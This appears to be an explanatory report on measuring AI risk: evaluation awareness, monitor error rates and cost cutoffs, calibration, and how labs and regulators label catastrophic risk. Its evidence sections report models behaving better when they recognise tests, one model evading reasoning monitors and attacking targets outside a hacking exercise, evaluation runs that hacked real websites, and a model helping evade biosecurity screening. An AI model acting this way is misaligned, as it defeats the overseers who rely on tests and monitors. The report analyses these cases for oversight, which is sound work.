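If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate can be slightly or far too low, depending on how often it recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, the measured rate is 0.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate is 0.01%, a hundred times too low. In the second case, only about 30 of 3,000 clean runs are informative, so the upper limit on the true failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

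The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that the test's designers might want it to refuse a dangerous instruction to pour a liquid, then decided that they probably wanted it to pour, and poured.

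Experiments that change the model's reasoning directly are better evidence, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which this had little or no effect on open models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an intervention on activations instead. Developers had trained a model to behave differently in tests, and adjusting its activations made it act in a test as it did with real users.

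Some evaluators consider the problem serious enough to withhold a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to assess a leading model because it so often mentioned being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41% to 51% of Astra's test runs, depending on how much the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that, because of these remarks and its short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Here, reporting the category "no verdict" is more informative than reporting a rate of 0.17% alone.

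Coding agents still sometimes recognise deployment simulations as tests. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison between the two models is therefore more reliable than the absolute rates, although this check only covers awareness that a monitor can see.

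Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and if it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are simulated, the exercise overstates the danger. But the institute also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers went out of bounds after saying that parts of a real environment were simulated.

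## What misclassification costs and when a number is worth having

A diagnostic's error rates can be acceptable for one use but not another. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe has a detection rate of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it did equally well in a service where 100 of every 100,000 interactions are harmful, it would catch 43 of them and miss 57. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless interactions, so only about 4% of its 1,042 flags would be right.

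If the service blocks every flagged interaction, it turns away about 23 harmless users for each attack it stops. Blocking is worthwhile only if missing an attack is more than 23 times as bad as turning away a harmless user, which is plausible for bioweapons but not for insults.

If people review the flagged interactions instead, 4% looks much better. A reviewer would find 43 attacks in the 1,042 flagged interactions, compared with about one in the same number chosen at random. At five minutes each, reading the flagged interactions takes about 87 hours, or two hours per attack found.

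A third option is to have another model recheck the flags. If it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones, about 39 harmful and 20 harmless interactions remain, so two-thirds of the final flags are right. The probe's false alarms now usually take only computing time, so the service can lower the probe's cutoff to catch some of the 57 attacks it missed.

### When a label beats a wrong number

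Suppose 1,000 cases each have a 2% chance of being harmful, and missing a harmful case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Ignoring all the cases would miss 20 harmful ones on average, which is as bad as 1,980 false alarms. Reviewing them all would produce 980 false alarms on average, if each harmless case reviewed counts as one.

Suppose the true risk is 2%, but the monitor reports 0.4%. The cutoff for these costs is 1%, so a user who trusts the number ignores every case and loses 1,000 more than if they had reviewed them all. A "review" label with a correctly set boundary would have led the user to review the cases.

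The same label misleads a user for whom a miss costs only 19. Acting on the label costs this user 980, while ignoring the cases would cost 380. The wrong number would not change this user's decision, because 0.4% and 2% are both below their cutoff of 5%.

| Cost of a miss | Cutoff | Ignoring all | Reviewing all | User who trusts "0.4%" | User who trusts "review" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 380 | 980 | Ignores (right) | Reviews (loses 600) |
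| 99 | 1% | 1,980 | 980 | Ignores (loses 1,000) | Reviews (right) |
| 999 | 0.1% | 19,980 | 980 | Reviews (right) | Reviews (right) |

The fivefold error harms only users whose cutoffs lie between 0.4% and 2%, while the label misleads everyone whose cutoff is above 2%. A number therefore needs to be accurate near the cutoffs people use, but it can be badly wrong elsewhere without changing a decision.

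The size of the loss depends on how far the true probability $p$ is from the cutoff $c$. Subtracting the expected cost of the better action from that of the worse one gives

$$\text{loss from the wrong decision} = (C_{FP} + C_{FN}) \times |p - c|$$

For the user with a 1% cutoff, the loss from this mistake is 100 × 0.01 = 1 per case. If the true risk had been 1.1%, the loss would have been only 0.1 per case.

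This comparison makes the label look better than it is, because the developer must have had evidence about the true risk to place the boundary correctly. If the developer had enough labelled cases to estimate a risk of 2%, they could have corrected the number and served all three users. The label is better when the evidence covers only one cutoff and all the users share that cutoff.

A boundary that is right for one group of cases can also be wrong for another. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) examined 418,025 visits to a US emergency department that sorts patients into five levels of urgency. Patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of death or early admission to intensive care of patients aged 18 to 64 assigned to the same levels.

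### Costs hidden in a recommendation

A language model that recommends an action instead of giving a probability also applies a ratio of costs, usually without stating it. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured this ratio for six models at three levels of reasoning. They asked each model how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. They found the probability cutoff that best explained the recommendations. The cost ratios implied by these cutoffs varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning.

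An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, and found that its probabilities ranked patients well. When they told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

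Lowering a cutoff normally adds false alarms, so the hidden ratio is probably not the whole explanation. The default recommendations also seem to have used the model's own estimates poorly. The sample is narrow. It contains 64 emergencies, but each written case appears in 16 versions, which suggests that only four are distinct.

### Calibration for the decisions people make

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start from the principle that an error in a prediction matters only if it could change a decision. They call predictions decision-calibrated for a set of users if each user can work out, from the predictions alone, the average loss from acting on them. For every loss function $\ell$ in the set and every decision rule $\delta$ that suits one of these users,

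$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p))\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the real outcome and $\hat Y$ is a simulated one drawn from the predicted probability $\hat p$. The left side is the loss the user expects, and the right side is the loss the user gets.

The report of 0.4% fails this test even for the user who loses 19 per miss. That user is right to ignore the cases, but expects to lose 76 by doing so and actually loses 380. The difference matters to anyone who must set aside money or staff to handle the failures.

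Errors that don't affect decisions can cancel out. Suppose a monitor reports a 0.2% risk for 1,000 cases whose true risk is 0.6%, and a 0.6% risk for another 1,000 whose true risk is 0.2%. A user who reviews only cases above 1% will review none of them and correctly expect eight harmful cases in total. If the cutoff were 0.4% instead, the user would review the safer half and ignore the more dangerous one.

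Zhao and colleagues prove that for one fixed loss function and $K$ possible actions, $K$ different predictions are enough to preserve every decision. An overseer who can pass, review or stop a case therefore needs only three numbers, which could be the average risk in each category. Reporting one of these numbers is then the same as reporting a category with a stated risk. If users have different loss functions, they may need more numbers.

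A test of one recalibration method used photographs of skin lesions, with a hospital deciding whether to treat each patient. Before recalibration, the hospital's loss was generally much greater than the predictions implied. Afterwards, the actual and predicted losses almost matched, but the decisions improved only slightly across 500 randomly generated loss functions. The method's guarantee applies to the average over many cases, so any particular decision can still be wrong.

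An evaluator who doesn't know the users' costs can check every range of scores. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, do this with a measure called Cutoff Calibration Error. It finds the range $I$ where the scores $f$ and the outcomes differ most, counting how many cases fall in it:

$$\sup_{I}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f)\,\mathbf{1}\{f \in I\}\bigr]\bigr|$$

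If the losses from a miss and a false alarm are scaled to add up to 1, taking the scores at face value adds at most twice this error to a user's loss per case, compared with the best possible cutoff. This bound is too weak to help when harm is rare and the loss from a miss is very large. Suppose 0.1% of cases are harmful and a monitor scores every case at zero. This error, like expected calibration error, is then only 0.001. But if the loss is 999 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the bound allows an extra loss of 2 per case, which is more than the loss from stopping everyone.

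### Comparing rules when costs are uncertain

Decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced for medical tests, compares rules over a range of cutoffs. It counts the unsafe cases a rule catches and subtracts its false alarms, converted at the exchange rate that each cutoff implies. With a base rate $b$ and a cutoff $c$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{detection rate} \times b \;-\; \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-b) \times \frac{c}{1-c}$$

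At a 10% cutoff, nine false alarms cancel out one correct detection. The analyst also calculates the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing, since a diagnostic that does worse than either isn't worth using. For the monitor that detects 43% of attacks, the results per 100,000 interactions are:

| Cutoff | Miss compared with false alarm | Flag nothing | Use the monitor | Flag everything |
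|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,999 times as bad | 0 | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| 1% | 99 times as bad | 0 | 32.9 | −909 |
| 5% | 19 times as bad | 0 | −9.6 | −5,158 |

The monitor is the best of the three if a miss is between about 23 and 1,735 times as bad as a false alarm. Two overseers who put that ratio at 50 and 500 can therefore agree to use the monitor without agreeing on the ratio.

Decision curves can also compare a yes-or-no flag with a score. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use an invented example in which 10% of men considering a prostate biopsy have a dangerous cancer. A model that estimates each man's risk does better than a yes-or-no test for risk cutoffs for biopsy from about 3% to 20%, the highest they consider reasonable. Below that range, it is better to biopsy everyone.

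The model's advantage depends on calibration. If all its estimates were ten times too low, a man with a 40% risk would see 4% and might refuse the biopsy.

Flores and colleagues average the loss over plausible cutoffs only, and show that this can change which model looks best. Medical guidelines differ on whether to offer a preventive drug from a breast-cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned for a 2% cutoff had an overall Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of the other three models. But between 1.66% and 3%, its average loss was about 18% lower than theirs.

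### More than two categories

With three or more categories, a label can be wrong by one level or by two, and the costs may be very different. A cost matrix lists the cost of each combination. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, propose this one for clinics in Nigeria:

| What the patient needs | Treat at the clinic | Refer today | Refer immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at the clinic | 0 | 1 | 3 |
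| Referral today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Immediate referral | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The best label is the one with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most likely one. For example, a patient might have a 70% chance of needing only the clinic, a 20% chance of needing referral today and a 10% chance of needing immediate referral. Treating the patient at the clinic has an expected loss of 3.0 (0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20), compared with 1.5 for referral today and 2.5 for immediate referral.

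Gabriel and Olawuyi tested three language models on 200 invented cases, half of them emergencies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, never kept an emergency patient at the clinic, so its detection rate is 100% if referral later that day counts as success, but 23% if only immediate referral counts.

The reported average costs don't match the reported matrix and error counts, so the table below gives recalculated costs. The last column applies the same error rates to a hypothetical clinic where 1% of patients need immediate referral and 9% need referral today. The ranges allow for mild cases being referred either today or immediately.

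| Average cost per patient | Test cases (50% emergencies) | Clinic with 1% emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.6–1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9–1.0 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Refer everyone immediately | 1.2 | 2.9 |

On the test cases, the small model's penalty is three times that of referring everyone immediately. In the clinic, its penalty is the lowest of all the options because it seldom refers mild cases, even though it delays 77% of emergencies. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think the penalty for delaying an emergency should be more than 8, and should raise it in the matrix.

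Other medical studies also count severe errors separately, but these errors are rare, which makes it hard to compare models on them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested 150 answers from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 7 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 and Grok 4.1 in 20, a statistically significant difference. The errors were severe in 2, 5 and 8 answers respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

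In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) sorted 300 patient messages into four triage levels. Their four leading language models never rated an emergency two or more levels too low, but the sample had only 26 emergencies, so the true rate of such errors could be as high as 11%. The second-highest level, "urgent clinician review", was the least reliable. When two models agreed on it, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

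Even the total number of errors depends on what counts as an error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of understated urgency from 2% to 17.2%, but the study with the lowest rate may have counted only errors likely to cause harm.

A label also doesn't show how close the decision was. Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026), in *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*, point out that this makes it hard to measure how nearly calibrated a set of labels is. For categories with a suitable order, they use the cost matrix to build a continuous score and then convert it into a label. A developer who does this can report both the score and the label.

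### Irreversible harm and costs nobody can state

All these calculations need a finite figure for the harm a miss would cause. If one miss could kill thousands of people, an overseer may be unable or unwilling to name one. As that figure grows, the cutoff falls towards zero.

Uncertainty about very small risks favours a cautious category. The decision can depend on whether the risk is 0.01% or 0.001%, and developers can rarely tell which it is. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. An overseer can release a held case later but can't undo a death. If a miss is 20,000 times as bad as running a reliable check, checking is worthwhile at any probability above 0.005%, so a rough judgement is often enough.

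If missing a harmful interaction really had an unlimited cost, though, a team would have to stop every interaction, since none has exactly zero probability of being harmful. Anyone who lets some interactions pass has put a limit on that cost, and a category doesn't show what the limit is. Caution also takes up reviewers' time. If a team can read only 500 of the 1,042 flagged interactions, it needs at least a ranking to do better than choosing at random, which would find about 21 of the 43 harmful ones.

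False alarms can cause irreversible harm too. Someone who asks which two medicines are deadly together may be planning a murder, or may be a parent whose child has just swallowed both, so refusing to answer isn't clearly the cautious choice.

The alternative is to report an explicit range of probabilities. Suppose experts put the risk between 0.2% and 2%, and think a miss is between 1,000 and 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff for stopping a case is then between about 0.01% and 0.1%. The whole risk range is above that, so they can agree to stop the case without agreeing on exact figures. If they put the risk between 0.005% and 0.5% instead, the decision would depend on whose figures were right, and they would know that more evidence could change it. The label "high risk" could describe either case, so readers couldn't tell from it whether more evidence could change the decision.

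When a range includes the cutoff, it doesn't determine the decision, and someone under pressure to approve a case can choose the more convenient end. The overseer therefore needs a default. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask for the costs when nobody has stated them, or apply a stated default that puts safety first. The default could be "review anything above 0.1%, which treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm". This default is a cautious category, but users can see the ratio and change it if they disagree.

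## How release decisions use categories, numbers and words

A monitor's owner can adjust a default rule such as "review anything above 0.1%" as results come in, but a company releases each model only once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore describe dangerous levels of capability or risk in words, test each new model, and have senior staff judge which description fits.

### Levels and who assigns them

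The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model counts as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and as Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject.

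The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a middle category. For each critical capability level, DeepMind sets a lower alert threshold on its tests and more closely assesses any model that reaches it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025, but DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), which a governance body must approve before general release.

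Anthropic used to tie a fixed set of safeguards to each capability threshold. Since February 2026 it has put more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which it publishes every few months in a report covering all its models. It still uses thresholds. A model crosses CB-1, for example, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of one of the company's assessments. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold, and responded with real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

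### GPT-6.2: a Critical model that OpenAI released

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), one group of tests informs the decision on whether a model is High for biology, and another the decision on whether it is Critical. The company reached these ratings:

| | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
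| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

A model rated "Critical" can still be released, and OpenAI released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The rating determines how good the safeguards have to be. The High and Critical labels don't show whether the safeguards are good enough, which is a separate judgement.

GPT-6.2 Astra's biology rating stayed at "High" while testers found a gap in its safeguards and OpenAI repaired it, so anyone who saw only the rating would have known about neither. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, which got access to several versions of the same underlying model on 26 October. One version had OpenAI's external filters switched off, to show whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests.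 It rarely refused to help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the repair restored a second layer of protection.

A coarse level can also come with a rule for cases of doubt. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI could decide this without a probability because its policy called for caution when it couldn't rule out that level.

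The ratings also don't show how far the tests can be trusted. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that if a model is more aware of being tested but its alignment scores are similar, developers are losing ground. The argument is plausible, but the scores alone can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse in real use.

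### Anthropic's calculation in words

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the company comes closer to a calculation of risk. It covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic sorts misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown but present across a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown and present only in particular situations ("context-dependent"). It then splits the risk from each kind into three factors:

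$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that misalignment of that kind occurs, $H_i$ the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Where a calculation would have numbers, Anthropic has words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Prevention of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
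| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's definitions of terms such as "pervasive", "known" and "severe". None of these definitions gives a number for "low" or "very unlikely".

The risk these words imply depends on the scale used to define them. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for US intelligence analysts, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20% and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Suppose "somewhat likely" means the same as "likely". Safeguards would then fail to prevent 20% to 45% of the harm from pervasive misalignment, and multiplying by the 5% to 20% probability that such misalignment exists gives 1% to 9%. On the scale of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, "very unlikely" means at most 10% and "likely" at least 66%, so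 the same words give anything from zero to 3.4%. Few people would call a 9% chance of even part of a catastrophe "very low", so Anthropic presumably has much smaller probabilities in mind, but a reader can't tell how much smaller.

Much of the argument also relies on an assumption the factors share, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against their developers without leaving visible evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz doubts in particular that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, since a company that had failed to notice the misalignment would probably have failed to contain it too.

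There is some reason to question Anthropic's ability to notice problems. Mowshowitz points out that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs.

### One label for risk and confidence

Anthropic concluded that its argument supported a rating of "very low", but raised the overall label to "low" because it had become less certain. Its explanation, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, cites recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The company had also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. In its published review, the model wrote that the label change "was genuinely contested inside the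 company".

Raising the label because of uncertainty can be good arithmetic. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is badly wrong and the risk is really 1%. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.01\% + 0.1 \times 1\% \approx 0.11\%$$

That is eleven times the original figure. An overseer who weighs probabilities against losses should use 0.11%, even though the most likely value hasn't changed.

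But an overseer would also use 0.11% if everyone were sure of that figure, and delaying the release for further checks would then achieve little. A single label that conveys the average risk can't also show how much the estimate might change.

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists report likelihood separately from confidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and the IPCC has a separate scale for each. Anthropic has sometimes done something similar in words, such as when it described the risk of Mythos Preview contributing to novel weapons as "low with substantial uncertainty".

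Mowshowitz gives another reason why the overall risk couldn't be rated "very low". Anthropic treats misalignment that someone deliberately engineers as a separate risk and rates it "low". The overall risk includes this one, so it had to be at least "low".

Anthropic has used "very low" to describe different levels of risk. In 2025, it called the risk of sabotage by two Claude models "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company explained this as no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes, which defines one vague word with another. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had to add the comparison because "very low" alone couldn't show an increase within that category.

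Vague neighbouring labels are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card whose executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while a later section gave it as "very low".

### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of these judgements. In its most critical review, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe by automating research.

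METR found that a survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and framing that could have influenced the answers. It said its own earlier research showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the results. The wider argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

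If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected "very low". It accepted the label because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The label was probably right, even though the published argument for it was poor. An overseer who inferred from the correct label that the argument was sound might rely on the same kind of survey for the next, more capable model.

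By August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the pace of progress. After examining extensive private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it "plausible" that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organisations could therefore agree on the risk label while differing on whether the models had reached the point meant to trigger a response. Publishing an estimated speed-up with a range would show readers how close the models were to that point.

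Readers can't easily settle this question for themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

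The August report's section on misalignment got a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could examine the reasoning but not the logs and test results behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

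Outside assessments before a release also depend on what the company provides. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, and on what was known about earlier models. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. No formula turns such a mixture into a probability, so a number would have been as much a matter of judgement as a label, but readers could at least have seen what the judgement was.

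### How people read words like "unlikely"

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who shared responsibility for the estimate, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

Later experiments tested whether official definitions help. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from climate reports to 25 groups of people in 24 countries. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, interpreting "very unlikely" as too high a probability and "very likely" as too low. Adding the numerical range beside each word brought readers' interpretations closer to the official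 definitions and made the terms easier to tell apart. The pattern was similar across languages.

Readers interpret probability words much more accurately when the numerical range appears beside the word. In *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the terms in Directive 203 on 924 people. When readers saw only words, 32% of their interpretations matched the standard. The figure rose to 66% when the range was in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", which still left a third of interpretations wrong. Putting the definitions behind a link or in a pop-up box gave no substantial improvement, so a developer who defined "low" in an appendix would probably help few readers.

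These studies measured understanding rather than the quality of decisions. Most of the participants were less expert than the people who read risk reports at a company or regulator, although Kent's colleagues were also experts.

Neither standard is fine enough for catastrophic risks. The lowest band in Directive 203 is 1% to 5%, and the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is about 0.01%, which falls within the IPCC's lowest band. A developer would need several narrower bands below 1%, perhaps each covering a factor of ten. Writing "low (0.01–0.1% a year)" would let readers dispute the estimate without having to guess what "low" means.

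### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A company can define its limit as an amount of risk or as a level of capability. Aviation regulators use risk, and limit the probability of a failure that would destroy a large aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares the two approaches for AI. A risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the probability of a given amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold states what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards.

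"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm people want to avoid and let people compare different kinds of danger. The same capability can also be more or less dangerous depending on who has access to it and what defences exist. However, nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, whereas a developer can at least test a model's capabilities. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

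Suppose society will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of a successful attack with a biological weapon. If ten groups try each year, and each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, a model could raise each group's chance to 0.02% without exceeding that limit. The capability threshold would then be doubling an attacker's chance of success. If a hundred groups try, the model could raise each group's chance only to 0.011%, so the threshold would be a relative increase of 10%. The right threshold depends on the number of groups, which no test of the model can measure, and no experiment could detect a change from 0.01% to 0.011%.

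*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 paper by a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, tries to make such estimates systematically using nine models of cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimated these quantities for different scores on two hacking benchmarks. The team then sampled repeatedly from the range of estimates to get a distribution of possible harm.

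The result depends on the experts' estimates, which have not yet been confirmed by data from real attacks. Still, people can see from the separate steps where they disagree. If two analysts reach different totals because one expects twice as many attackers, they can look for evidence on the number of attackers. Anthropic's formula for misalignment would allow the same kind of discussion if the company replaced the words with ranges.

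Setting a capability threshold involves a judgement about risk. A company that puts the threshold at "significantly help" rather than "slightly help" has decided that slight help is an acceptable risk, without saying how large it thinks that risk is. The recommendation to rely on capability thresholds for the final decision is sensible for now, because developers can test whether a model reaches them. But it gives developers no reason to withhold the estimates behind the thresholds.

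### What the law requires

European and Californian rules require companies to assess catastrophic risks, but neither requires them to give a probability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must define measurable risk tiers in advance, which must be based on capabilities and may also use risk estimates. They must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

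Under the code, signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can choose the format. The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high", and a matrix with percentage ranges for probability and ranges of damage in euros for severity. Two companies could therefore both comply with estimates that can't be compared with each other.

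California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, but it sets no numerical threshold for "material".

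SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company's emails could show that it published "0.01%" when its staff believed 1%. It would be harder to show that "low" was false if the company had never defined it.

### When tests saturate and thresholds move

A test is saturated when models do so well that it can't measure further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, reports that the model scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. A low score on a hard test can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a perfect score can't distinguish a model that barely achieves it from one that is far more capable.

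Anthropic had this problem with automated research. In August 2026 it kept its rating at "low" but wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, describes the rating as "low" with noticeably less conviction. A label based on a saturated test can stay the same for several generations of models while the evidence for it gets weaker.

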